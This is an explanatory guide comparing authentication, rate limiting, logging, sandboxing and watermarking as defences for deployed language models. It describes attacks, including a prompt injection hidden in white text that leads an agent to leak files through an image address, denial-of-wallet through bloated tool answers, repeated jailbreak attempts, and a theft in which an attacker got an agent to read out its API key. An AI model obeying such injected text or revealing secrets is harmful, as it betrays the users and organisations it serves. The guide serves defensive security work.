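# Quick controls and stronger defences for deployed language models: rate limiting, sandboxing and watermarking compared

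## What are these defences, and what does each protect against?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that reads text and continues it one *token* (a short word or part of one) at a time. An organisation that puts an LLM into service adds other software around it, such as a login page, a store of documents, tools the model can call and a record of who asked what. The model and this software together form an LLM deployment. Attackers have reasons to attack every part of a deployment, since it costs money to run, often holds private data and can increasingly act outside the chat window.

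Advice on protecting a deployed language model often recommends five defences. Authentication, rate limiting and logging are standard for any web service and quick to switch on, while sandboxing tools and watermarking text take more engineering. The five act at different points between a question and its answer, and mostly against different people, but they can look like stronger and weaker alternatives when listed together. For example, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), recommends rate limits, sandboxing, logging, watermarking and access controls for a single risk that covers overload, runaway bills and model theft.

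### The path of one request

Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant to read a supplier's web page and email a summary to a colleague. The request travels through an API, the interface programs use to send requests to a model and receive its answers. Every request passes through a *gateway*, software that sits in front of the model, and two of the defences act there. *Authentication* checks who is making the request, using a login or an API key, a secret string that a program sends with its request. The software company Red Hat advises checking the identity of every automated participant as well as every human one. A *rate limit* then caps how many requests or tokens one account may use, or how much it may spend, in a given time. Red Hat gives the example of five requests per second for a service that only people use.

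Behind the gateway, the application assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the employee's question and any relevant documents. The model reads the prompt as one run of text and writes its reply token by token. *Watermarking* biases the choice of tokens during writing so that the finished text carries a statistical pattern that a reader will not notice but a detector with the key can find.

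The model does not yet have the supplier's page, so it first calls a *tool* (or plugin), which is outside software that can fetch pages, read files, send email or run code. A model that carries out a task through many such calls is an *agent*. A *sandbox* is an enforced boundary around the tool that limits which files, network addresses and credentials the tool can reach, whatever the model outputs. For example, the sandbox might let the page-fetching tool reach public websites but nothing on the company's internal network.

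When the page comes back, the application adds it to the prompt and runs the model again, so the model's input now includes text written by a stranger. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) describe this loop stage by stage in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* and warn that each repetition gives malicious data another chance to hijack the plan. After a few repetitions, the agent sends the email and the employee sees an answer. Throughout, *logging* records requests, answers and tool actions for later inspection.

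### Six threats

The simplest threat is *use without permission*, in which someone runs the model without an account or with another person's key. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of attacks and defences, includes a case of malware that steals a user's API key and uses it at the user's expense.

*Denial of wallet* is an attack that runs up the victim's bill for model use. The term comes from serverless computing, where customers pay for each operation. A stolen key is one way to mount the attack. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied another, which needs no key at all. Providers charge for the tokens a model reads, and an agent typically rereads the conversation so far at every step. A malicious tool that returns a bloated answer therefore makes the victim pay for that answer again at each later call. If the first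 prompt has P tokens, each tool answer T tokens, and the agent calls the model N times, the total input comes to

N × P + (N(N − 1) / 2) × T

tokens. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, tool answers of 2,000 and twenty calls, the model reads 400,000 tokens. Forty calls bring the total to 1.6 million, so doubling the length of the session quadruples the reading. Across 243 test runs on six families of models, the worst session read 14,293 times as much input as its own first call. The dearest attack session cost $3.40 at list prices, against at most $0.025 for a harmless one. These are small sums until somebody multiplies them by thousands of sessions, and the victim has logged in properly throughout.

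Some users make *repeated attempts to get a forbidden answer*, rewording a request until the model stops refusing it. They can study each reply to decide what to change next. Security researchers call a successful attempt a *jailbreak*.

*Copying a model by querying it* also takes many queries, but here the attacker wants ordinary answers, which they store and use to train another model. This technique is called *distillation*. Companies routinely distil their own large models into small ones, but the practice becomes a threat when the provider forbids it. It is hard to police because a single query made for copying can look just like a customer's question.

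*Prompt injection* is text in a document, web page or message that a model is given as data but follows as an instruction. The supplier's page in the example might contain, in white text on a white background, instructions to look up the employee's files and put their contents into the web address of an image. Microsoft (2025) describes how the browser then fetches the image from the attacker's server, which sends the data to the attacker without the user clicking anything. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) calls this pattern the confused deputy, an old term from computer security. The user gives the agent authority, and a stranger uses text to direct that authority to the stranger's own ends.

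Definitions of prompt injection vary. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's current list counts any input, even from a legitimate user, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. That definition includes jailbreaks. The narrower meaning is more useful for comparing defences because it separates jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, from injections through a web page, where the user is the victim.

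*Generated text passed off as human* differs from the rest because the deployment works as its owner intended. When a student hands in a generated essay or a shop posts generated reviews, the harm falls on a teacher or customer who has never used the system.

### Each defence against each threat

In the table, "prevents" means the attack fails while the defence works. "Limits" means the attack can still succeed, but for fewer people, in smaller quantity or with a shorter reach.

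| Threat | Authentication | Rate limiting | Logging | Sandboxing | Watermarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use without permission | prevents | limits | reveals afterwards | no effect | no effect |
| Denial of wallet | limits | limits | reveals afterwards | limits | no effect |
| Repeated attempts to get a forbidden answer | limits | limits | reveals afterwards | no effect | no effect |
| Copying a model by querying it | limits | limits | reveals afterwards | no effect | reveals afterwards |
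| Prompt injection that misuses a tool | no effect | no effect | reveals afterwards | limits | no effect |
| Generated text passed off as human | no effect | no effect | reveals afterwards | no effect | reveals afterwards |

Only one of the thirty cells is marked "prevents", and even there a thief with a valid key passes the check. Twelve are marked "no effect". A rate limit does nothing about the poisoned web page because the attacker needs only one request, and the victim makes it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang make the same distinction when they match defences to attackers. They recommend rate limits and throttling against people who send the model queries, and lists of approved sources, isolation of untrusted text and the fewest possible permissions against people who plant text where a model will later read it.

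Two defences that share a word in the same row of the table usually work in different ways. Against denial of wallet, for example, authentication limits who can run up the bill, a rate limit restricts how much they can run up, and a sandbox restricts which outside services could send the agent an excessively long answer. The sandbox permits tools that the organisation has already approved, so a spending cap has to be the main defence against the attack that Zhang and colleagues built.

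A provider that has kept its answers can also search them for a passage from a disputed essay. A watermark detector needs the key but no archive, and the provider could lend the detector to a university without opening anyone's conversations. Rate limiting and watermarking come closest to competing for the same money as defences against copying a model, but rate limiting slows the copier down, while watermarking may help to identify the copy.

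Logging has the same entry against every threat, which slightly overstates its value, because the entry is right only if the log holds the right details and somebody reads it. Moia and colleagues do not count a missing log as a threat in itself, but they treat it as a serious risk because data theft and other silent attacks interrupt nothing and may otherwise go unnoticed.

### Three yardsticks and four kinds of guarantee

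Comparing defences this unlike one another takes three yardsticks: strength of guarantee, engineering cost and ease of adoption.

*Strength of guarantee* means what a defence assures, against which attacker and under what conditions. One guarantee that can be checked is "A program in this sandbox cannot connect to an address that isn't on the allowed list, whatever the model writes, as long as the sandbox software has no vulnerabilities." "Stops prompt injection" is too vague to count because it specifies neither the attacker nor the conditions. The five defences offer four kinds of guarantee.

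A rate limit caps how much each account can use the model, whether its requests are harmless or hostile, so an attacker with ten accounts gets ten times the allowance. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vendor's summary of the current OWASP list, reports that counting requests alone is no longer enough, because one simple request can trigger a very resource-intensive computation.

Authentication puts an *enforced boundary* at the entrance to the deployment, and sandboxing puts one around its tools. Persuasive text does not change these boundaries, but they do not prevent misuse of what is inside them. A logged-in employee can still abuse the assistant, and an agent with permission to send email can still send the wrong email.

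Logging keeps a *record* but doesn't stop anything by itself. Watermarking provides *statistical evidence* that a model generated a text. The detector measures how unlikely the watermark's pattern would be in text produced without the key, and somebody has to choose the score above which a text counts as generated. If one human-written text in 10,000 triggers a false alarm at that score, a university that checks 200,000 human-written essays should expect about twenty wrong accusations. No setting eliminates both false alarms and misses, so anyone who acts on a result needs to know how often each occurs.

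*Engineering cost* is the work of building a defence, fitting it into the system and keeping it running, plus any slower answers or false alarms it causes. It depends heavily on what is already in place. Moia and colleagues note that an organisation running a model on its own premises must install and configure authentication, rate limiting and other defences itself, while a cloud provider's customer may be able to turn on the same tools with a single click. They add that the default settings can be weak enough to leave the system open to attack.

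*Ease of adoption* means whether an organisation in a given position can use the defence at all, and whether its users will tolerate it. This is not always a matter of cost. A company that rents a model through an API can put a rate limit in front of it, but normally cannot control how the provider's model picks its tokens, so it cannot add a watermark at that step however much it spends.

### Deterministic and probabilistic controls

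The difference between a boundary and statistical evidence reflects a wider division in LLM security between *deterministic* and *probabilistic* defences. Microsoft defines a deterministic defence as one whose design guarantees that a particular attack will fail, even if the model inside the system is unpredictable, and a probabilistic defence as one that makes an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some instances.

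In a June 2026 survey, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish defences that rely on the model's judgement from deterministic controls outside the model. Training a model to refuse, or warning it in the prompt that a web page is untrustworthy, makes good behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the model must still judge the text correctly. A deterministic control does not depend on that judgement. In their example, the model may propose a database query, but separate software checks the query's form and decides whether it may run. They would use such controls, which include sandboxed code execution, lists of permitted network destinations and transaction limits, wherever a security property can be expressed outside the model.

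Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls an LLM system "inherently confusable" and tells designers to focus on non-LLM safeguards that limit what the system can do. The argument is strong for tools, because an action has to pass through ordinary software that can block it.

It has two limits. The first is that fixed rules lack context and can take away much of what makes an agent useful, as Díaz and colleagues object. A rule that forbids email to outsiders would stop the poisoned web page from mailing out files, but it would also stop the employee from answering the supplier. Díaz and colleagues therefore want both sorts of control, layered. The second limit is that some properties can't be written as rules to check outside the model. Microsoft describes the deterministic detection of prompt injection as an open research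 problem, and no gateway can enforce a rule about what a student does with an essay after copying it from the chat window.

Even when a control is enforced deterministically, its outcome can depend on chance. A rate limit can hold a jailbreaker to exactly fifty attempts a day, but any of those attempts might succeed.

Whether a defence is deterministic or probabilistic doesn't depend on how quickly it can be set up. Rate limits and logins are quick and deterministic, while a warning in the system prompt, which somebody can write in five minutes, is probabilistic. Sandboxes and watermarks both take engineering, but sandboxes are deterministic and watermarks are probabilistic. Logging has both a deterministic and a probabilistic part. The gateway can record every request, but finding an attack among a million entries usually takes an anomaly detector, which will miss some attacks and flag some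 innocent users.

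## What do authentication and logging achieve, and what do they miss?

Authentication and logging work for a language model much as they do for any web service, but the risks are different. A stolen key gives a thief access to expensive computation that can be resold within hours, and conversation logs contain things people would not type into an ordinary web form.

### What each form of authentication proves

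The simplest credential is an API key, which the gateway looks up on every request. A match proves only that the sender has the key. A typical key works from any computer until someone revokes it, so anyone who copies it can use it. Red Hat advises developers to avoid API keys where they can.

Keys also leak easily. Thieves collect them from public code repositories, and developers sometimes accidentally include them in a web page's code. A key can also start to give access to more services after its owner has published it. *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum by a member of the family behind a small Brazilian tyre shop, describes how a key meant for Google Maps came to work for Gemini, Google's language model. The family was billed $14,000. Techzine reports that the company Truffle Security found 2,863 publicly exposed Google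 keys that also worked for Gemini.

A login proves that someone controls an account. Thieves can copy passwords, so many organisations add a second check. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lets its staff log in only with FIDO2, a standard under which the user's device answers a cryptographic challenge. It also restricts most services to devices it has approved. A stolen password is then useless, but staff must have the right device with them to log in.

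The weak point comes after login, when the site gives the browser a session token so that the user needn't log in again at every click. Anyone who copies the token can take over the session. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a criminal group that ran a fake sign-up portal for LLM users and tricked visitors into pasting in data that contained such a token, so the group needed neither the password nor the second check.

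Short-lived tokens with narrow permissions reduce what a thief gains, since permission to read one calendar for an hour is far less useful than a permanent key. Under OAuth, the usual standard, the user logs in, sees what a program wants to do and approves it. The program then receives a token that covers only those actions and can expire soon afterwards. The token proves that someone in control of the account approved them. Users have to go through consent screens, and developers have to implement a more intricate exchange. In one step, the program generates a random secret and sends only a scrambled form of it with the request for approval. It must produce the original to collect its token, so an eavesdropper who intercepts the approval code alone can't use it.

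Developers often get this exchange wrong. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 119 servers that offer tools to AI agents and use OAuth to protect them. It found 325 flaws, with at least one on every server. Many of the flaws could expose private data or let an attacker take over an account. Of the 2,428 servers that used OAuth, the team could test only these 119 from end to end, so the flaw rate among the rest may differ.

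*Identity verification* requires the most from the user. The provider checks a passport or company registration, as a bank does, to tie the account to a real person or firm that it can ban or sue. METR mentions that some models already have these "know your customer" restrictions. Verification makes it harder to open false accounts in bulk, but it does little about a stolen key, because the thief operates under somebody else's verified name.

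### Servers with no login

Some operators run a model with no authentication, often without realising it. Ollama, a popular free program for running open models on one's own hardware, has no built-in login. A standard installation accepts requests only from the same machine, but the official setup for Docker, a tool for packaging software, accepts them on every network connection the machine has. Unless a firewall blocks outside requests, anyone on the internet can then use it.

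Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Ollama in the Wild*. Every day from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026, they contacted all public IPv4 addresses (the older of the two kinds of internet address) on Ollama's standard port. They counted each address that returned a valid Ollama reply, then requested its list of models and software version. They sent no prompts. Scans failed on three days, leaving 362 days of data.

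The scan found 10,473 open addresses on the first day and 16,059 on the last. Over the year it found 152,137 different addresses, of which 26.4% appeared on a single day and 10.3% on at least 90 days. Few operators updated their software. Xu and colleagues picked five known vulnerabilities and followed the addresses whose software was older than the fix, and at most 2.9% had upgraded by the end of the year.

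The daily figure is the better guide to how many servers are open at once, since the yearly total counts a server again whenever its address changes. But it may be too low, because Xu and colleagues looked only at the standard port. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, a smaller survey by an internet-scanning company, found over a quarter of Ollama servers on other ports. The daily figure may also overstate how many models a stranger can use at a given moment. When Censys sent two harmless test prompts to the 10,600 servers it had found, only about 1,500 answered either of them.

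Where the model does answer, the stranger gets free computing power and can download, copy or delete models on the machine. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and Censys that found 175,108 hosts over 293 days, describes a more serious risk. If the model is connected to company documents, a visitor can ask it which API keys appear in them. Over 48% of the hosts advertised the ability to call tools, but that label describes the model and doesn't show that a tool is connected.

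Zhou and colleagues searched for public servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data, and found 7,973 live servers that completed a proper MCP handshake. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools with no authentication, 29% relied on a fixed key or token, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed a company's internal customer database, from which anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. *Exposed by Design* (2026) traces part of the problem to hosting platforms that give each new server a public web address without requiring a login.

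### Stolen keys and who pays

Security researchers call the theft of model access *LLMjacking*. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports that it has become a business with its own suppliers and retailers. In one case that Help Net Security takes from the report, a thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. The thief was supplying Jet Night, an underground service that sells unlimited model use for about $60 a month. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that the researchers have seen charges above $100,000 in a single day.

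Small firms can lose far more relative to their size. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico who reported that someone used their key to run up $82,314 in charges in 48 hours. They normally spent about $180 a month. Google responded that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials. The sums come from the developers' own post, and the developers dispute suggestions that they knowingly exposed the key.

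METR (2026) gives a fuller account of a theft it suffered. In March 2026 one of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a Google login. The web application, built largely with AI-written code, had a *fail-open* fault, meaning that when the login check broke, the application let everyone in. The fault was not visible on the screen. METR suspects that the attacker was searching newly registered websites for names connected with LLMs. After finding the server, the attacker asked an agent for its API key, got it, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over the next three weeks.

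Here the login was strong in theory, but the key behind it was a fixed secret that an agent could read out. A login page that works today may also stop working later, so the practical check is to visit the service regularly without credentials and confirm that it refuses access.

### Why a login does not stop prompt injection

Even a flawless login system would not protect an employee whose assistant reads a supplier's web page containing an attacker's hidden instructions, because the attacker never logs in. The employee signs in properly, the gateway approves the request, and the assistant fetches the page, which brings the instructions into the prompt during a legitimate session. If the assistant then opens the employee's files, it presents the employee's own valid token, so the file server accepts it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call this *indirect* prompt injection, because the application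 itself carries the attacker's text into the prompt.

Narrow permissions reduce the damage an injected instruction can do. If the token lets the agent read only one folder, the instruction can't open the others. This protection comes from *authorisation*, the rules on what an identity may do, so also checking the employee's passport would not limit the damage further.

### What a useful log holds

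A log needs to record enough for an investigator to reconstruct such an event. Ordinary web logs don't, because they typically hold only a time, an address and a status code.

| Recorded item | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Account and network address | whose credentials made the request, and from where |
| Prompt and answer | what the user asked for and received |
| Retrieved documents | which outside text entered the prompt |
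| Tool calls and their arguments | which file the agent opened, or whom it emailed |
| Policy decisions | which checks allowed or blocked each step |
| Model version | whether the behaviour began with an update |

In the supplier example, the prompt on its own looks innocent because the employee only asked for a summary and an email. The stored copy of the page shows the white text, and the tool arguments show where the data went. Rerunning the request is a poor substitute for these records, because the model may act differently and the supplier may have changed the page. Red Hat also cites the model's variability as a reason to keep inputs and outputs.

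By contrast, Meta's *Security in production*, a guide for companies that run its Llama models, tells them never to log raw prompts or answers. Its sample record holds the time, the account's role, the network address, the model's endpoint, two results from security filters, and a *hash* of the prompt, a short fingerprint computed from its text. An investigator who already has a suspicious prompt can compute its hash and look for a match, but can't recover an unknown prompt from the hash alone. The sample has no field for retrieved documents or tool arguments either. Such a record would help trace a stolen key but would be of little use in explaining the poisoned page.

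### The delay between an event and its detection

A log prevents nothing unless a person or a program reads it in time to act. With a stolen key, the loss depends on the delay in a simple way:

loss = spending per minute × (minutes until someone notices + minutes until someone revokes the key)

*~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* (2026), another victim's post on Google's forum, reports a theft of about $6,000 in about 40 minutes, or $150 a minute. If an alert on unusual traffic goes off after 5 minutes and revoking the key takes another 10, the loss at that rate is 15 × $150 = $2,250. If the owner instead relies on billing data, which took 10 hours to appear in the tyre shop's case, and no cap stops the spending, the loss is 610 × $150 = $91,500, even though the log holds the same entries in both cases. At the rate of the Jet Night theft, around $2,000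 a minute, even the quick response would cost about $30,000, so an organisation with a large account also needs a spending cap.

Automated monitoring helps. In the $6,000 case, Google's systems suspended the project shortly after the spike, which was obvious because the project had sat idle for months. Unusual usage was harder to spot at METR, where staff routinely ran huge evaluations and had grown used to odd rate-limit errors, many of them spurious. The internal dashboard didn't show all users which requests the provider had rejected for exceeding a limit. The credits were free, so no bill arrived and no budget ran out. METR has since added spending alerts where its providers allow them and worked to remove meaningless alerts.

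Help Net Security describes a group that tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off an alarm. A rule based on volume will miss this testing. One based on unfamiliar network addresses may catch it, but will also bother employees who travel.

The delay before an alert matters less when the harm is complete in a single step. If a poisoned page makes an agent send out a confidential file, the file is out within seconds, and an alert five minutes later can only help the company change passwords and warn the people affected. In such cases, the log mainly helps the company find out what happened and prevent a repeat.

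### Logs as a target

A complete log does the most damage if it leaks. Users paste passwords, medical details and unreleased contracts into prompts, and retrieved documents add material the user may never have looked at. Agents can add secrets too, as when the attacker got METR's agent to reveal its key. A complete transcript of that exchange would have contained a working key. Meta warns that unprotected prompt logs become a "rich target", and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include insiders with log access among the attackers they list.

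Full logging also conflicts with *zero data retention*, a promise some providers make to customers not to keep prompts or answers after the model has replied. METR uses some public models on these terms. A provider that honours the promise can't later read the conversation in which an attack took place. The three usual ways of handling this conflict each give up something an investigator might want.

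Redaction software replaces names, card numbers and other personal details with placeholders before anything reaches the log. Meta recommends a reversible version that keeps a separate means of restoring the originals, which must be protected as carefully as an unredacted log. Redaction can also remove evidence of an attack, such as the address where an injected instruction sent files, because addresses are the kind of detail the software is meant to remove.

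Deleting logs quickly limits how much a thief can take at once, but it can also erase the evidence of a slow attack. The theft from METR lasted three weeks, and an organisation that deletes its logs after seven days would have lost the record of how such an intruder got in. Where the law does not set the retention period, an organisation can base it on how long its past incidents took to discover.

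Separate access keeps the data but limits who can read it. In Meta's scheme, a security auditor can read the audit logs but can't change anything, and the staff who deploy models can't see any production data. Of the three options, this one loses the least information for an investigator, but it requires customers to trust the provider's internal rules. Customers who don't want to rely on that trust may prefer zero data retention.

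An organisation can avoid much of the conflict by handling *metadata* (the account, time, network address, token count and cost of each request) separately from content. Metadata is usually enough to spot a stolen key and reveals far less than the conversations, though it still shows who used the system and when. An organisation might therefore keep metadata for a year and content for two weeks. Prompt injection is harder to spot this way because the decisive evidence is in the text. Under zero data retention, only the customer can keep that text, and the customer must then protect it.

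### What the other defences need from these two

A rate limit works only if requests can be tied to an identity. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google's description of a thief who evaded rate limits by continuously creating and deleting service accounts, which are accounts for programs rather than people. The stolen credentials allowed the thief to create these accounts, and each new one had a fresh allowance. A limit on the whole organisation's spending would have been harder to evade. Outsiders exploit the same weakness when they open many fraudulent accounts, which providers try to link using request metadata.

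A sandbox should log what it blocks. Suppose it stops the page-fetching tool from contacting an address that isn't on the allowed list. The data stays inside, but the blocked connection may be the only sign that the supplier's page is hostile. If the sandbox doesn't log it, another employee's agent can read the same page the next day, perhaps with permission to send email. The log entry should include the account, the tool, the address and the document the model had just read, so that someone can block the page for everyone.

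## What can a rate limit guarantee?

A rate limit only counts usage, so it can guarantee that each account stays under a cap, but it can't guarantee anything about what the account asks for.

### The token bucket

The usual way of counting, the *token bucket*, comes from computer networking. Shenker and Wroclawski (1997), in *General Characterization Parameters for Integrated Service Network Elements*, an internet standard, used it to describe a sender's traffic with two numbers, a rate and a bucket depth. The tokens in the bucket are permits to send something and have nothing to do with tokens of text, so "permits" is the clearer word. For requests to a model, the algorithm works like this:

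1. Each account starts with a full bucket of B permits.
2. When a request arrives, the gateway works out how long ago it last updated the bucket and adds r permits for each unit of time since then. It discards any permits above B.
3. If the bucket holds at least one permit, the gateway removes one and lets the request through.
4. Otherwise it refuses the request and removes nothing.

The gateway needs to store only two numbers per account, the permits left and the time of the last update. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (2026) adds that a resource-intensive action can use several permits.

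*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, gives the example of a bucket that holds four permits and gains one every three milliseconds. If packets arrive one millisecond apart, the first five get through. The sixth fails because the bucket then holds only two thirds of a permit.

The guarantee follows directly. In a period of length T, an account can use the permits already in the bucket, at most B, plus those that arrive during the period, at most rT. It therefore makes at most

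B + rT

requests. With B = 60 and r = 60 per minute, that is 120 requests in the first minute and 660 in the first ten. A simpler counter that resets every minute also lets 120 requests through, but they can all arrive within two seconds, half just before the reset and half just after. The bucket would allow 62 in those two seconds. A provider that wants smoother traffic can shrink the bucket, or apply a second one with a small capacity to control bursts.

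The bound assumes that every gateway machine uses the same count. Ten machines with separate buckets would give each account ten allowances, and two machines that read the same last permit at the same moment might both use it. *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits* (2026) describes a limiter that avoids this by checking for a permit and deducting it from a shared record in one indivisible step. The limiter fails open, letting calls through when the record is unavailable, which keeps the service running but suspends the guarantee.

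### Why limits count tokens and money

Two requests to a language model can differ in size by a factor of thousands, so a count of requests is a poor measure of use. Anthropic's *Rate limits* documentation for the Claude API lists separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. For the company's Fable 5 models, the lowest standard limits are 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens. At those limits, an account that sends 100,000-token documents uses up its input allowance for the minute after five requests. An account that sends 50-token questions can reach the request limit first if the answers are also short.

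Counting tokens is harder than counting requests because nobody knows the length of an answer until the model has written it. Anthropic estimates the number of input tokens at the start of a request, corrects the estimate during the request, and counts output tokens as the model produces them.

Even a limit that counts tokens does not determine how much a customer is charged. According to *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (2026), commercial providers typically quote different prices for input, output and sometimes *cached* tokens, which are input the provider has recently processed and stored. Anthropic leaves tokens read from the cache out of its default input limit but still charges for them at a reduced price. In its example, an account with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million if 80% come from the cache. Spending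 therefore needs a separate cap, which Anthropic sets at $500, $1,000 and $200,000 a month for its three standard tiers.

With these counts in place, a rate limit can firmly guarantee only that a single identity cannot use or spend more than a set amount in a set time, regardless of what it sends or what the model answers.

### How firm is the spending ceiling?

A spending cap is only as firm as the meter behind it. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* tells customers that the monthly cap on a project takes effect with a delay of about ten minutes, and that they must pay for whatever they use in the meantime. The real ceiling is

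cap + spending per minute × minutes of delay

A customer on Google's developer forum reported a bill of €54,000 in 13 hours, or about €69 a minute. According to a reply in that thread, *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, Google now cuts off accounts in its first paid tier at $250 a month by default, with the same ten-minute delay. With that cap, steady spending of €69 a minute would have led to an overrun of about €690 and a total bill of less than €1,000. At the Jet Night thief's rate, the overrun would have been about $20,000. Limits on tokens per minute can reduce the overrun by restricting how much an account can spend before the cap takes effect.

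Tom's Hardware reports that one of three Mexican developers whose Gemini key was stolen called for a spending cap on each API and an automatic freeze when usage jumps.

A cap can also let a thief cause an outage. When a customer reaches its tier's monthly cap, Anthropic pauses access until the first of the next month unless the customer obtains a higher limit. A thief who uses up the budget on the third of the month could leave the customer's product without a model for four weeks. Anthropic lets customers set lower limits for separate workspaces, so a company can run an experimental agent and its customer service in different workspaces and lose only the agent if that workspace reaches its limit.

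### A ten-cent limit on an agent's session

An account-wide cap is slow to stop a single runaway agent because one session uses only a tiny part of a monthly budget. Zhang and colleagues also tested a per-session limit in their September 2026 study of denial-of-wallet attacks, which used tools that return bloated answers. They first priced 69 attack sessions and nine harmless ones at the providers' list prices.

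| | Harmless sessions (9) | Attack sessions (69) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | $0.014 | $0.820 |
| Median cost | $0.014 | $0.715 |
| Largest cost | $0.025 | $3.404 |
| Sessions above $0.10 | 0 | 51 |

Their *circuit breaker* adds up the price of each call's input and output. Once the total passes $0.10, it blocks the next call. It cannot undo the call that crossed the limit, so a session can cost up to $0.10 plus the price of one call. The team built seven test sessions to avoid triggering one or another of its checks, and the most expensive cost $0.105. When the team switched off a separate check for sudden growth in the prompt, one recorded attack reached $0.151 before the remaining checks stopped it.

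Together, the breaker and three other checks, on prompt size, prompt growth and the number of tool calls, stopped all 41 recorded multi-step attacks at each of three settings. These attacks were replayed, so the attacker could not react to the defence. In 25 live sessions, the checks blocked 23 attacks before the next paid call, and a provider's own size limit stopped the other two.

The $0.10 breaker would not have stopped 18 of the 69 priced attacks. Each of those 18 cost ten cents or less, but ten thousand such attacks could cost up to $1,000, so the account also needs its own spending cap.

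The ten-cent budget was tight for longer work, though it looks generous judging by the nine harmless sessions. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 24 legitimate multi-step tasks with the breaker as the only check. The agent finished 13, and the breaker interrupted nine. They then let the budget rise to $0.13 and $0.16 as the surrounding software confirmed that the agent had reached set milestones. The agent's own reports of progress did not count. With this change, the agent finished 22 of the 24 tasks, and the average cost rose only from $0.099 to $0.113.

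Caching accounts for some of that gap. The team ran every task under both rules and alternated the order. Under the fixed limit, four of 12 runs succeeded when it went first and nine of 12 when it went second, when more of the input was probably in the provider's cache. The rising budget still did better, with 11 of 12 runs succeeding in either position. However, the comparison covers only one model from one provider, and an organisation would have to set a threshold based on its own traffic.

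### How repeated attempts add up

A rate limit also restricts how often someone can try for an answer the model should refuse. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a model's refusals (p = 0.001), someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who makes 1,000 has about a 63% chance.

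Attackers learn from refusals, so real attempts are not independent, but the formula still gives an upper bound. If p is the highest chance of success that any single attempt can have, whatever came before it, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) proves this bound for attempts to extract training data.

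A more serious simplification is that p is the same for every target (a particular forbidden request). In practice, a model may refuse some targets almost every time and others much less reliably. A *Beta distribution* is a standard way to describe probabilities that vary like this. Beta(0.5, 499.5) has the same mean as before, 0.5 / 500 = 0.001, but about a quarter of targets have a p below 0.0001, while a tenth have a p above 0.0027.

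Averaged over all targets, the chance that all N attempts fail is now close to √(500 / (500 + N)). The two cases compare as follows.

| Attempts on each target | Success if p is always 0.001 | Success if p varies around 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 42% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 78% |

Success grows more slowly in the right-hand column because the easy targets are breached early, leaving the hard ones. After i failures on a target, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 0.5 / (500 + i), which falls from one in 1,000 on the first attempt to one in 3,000 after 1,000 failures.

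When p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, varies between targets, many targets withstand far more attempts than the simple formula predicts, but tightening the limit also helps less. Cutting the allowance from 1,000 attempts to 100 reduces the attacker's success rate nearly sevenfold if p is constant and about fivefold if it varies. A limit hardly protects the most vulnerable targets. If p is 0.05 for some request, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed more than 99% of the time, so the provider has to make the model refuse that request more reliably.

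A short test also can't distinguish the two cases, which differ by less than one percentage point at 100 attempts but by more than 20 at 10,000. The extrapolation depends on the distribution as well. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues from experiments on five open models that a log-normal distribution describes the variation better than a Beta. The log-normal has fewer extremely hard targets, so at very large budgets success would eventually rise faster than a Beta model predicts.

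For this reason, a success rate means little without the number of attempts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 jailbreak methods by giving each the same budget of calls to the model under attack. The researchers chose calls partly because quotas, rate limits and account suspensions make them scarce for a real attacker. The ranking changed with the budget. On one model, the method that was ahead after five calls (60.5% to 43.5%) was behind after 100 (91.5% to 96%).

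Rate limits would not stop the most efficient method in their results, which succeeded on 98.7% of requests, averaged over five models, and needed only about four calls per request. Any limit low enough to block an attack that short would be too low for ordinary customers. An automated judge decided what counted as success, and the models are no longer the newest.

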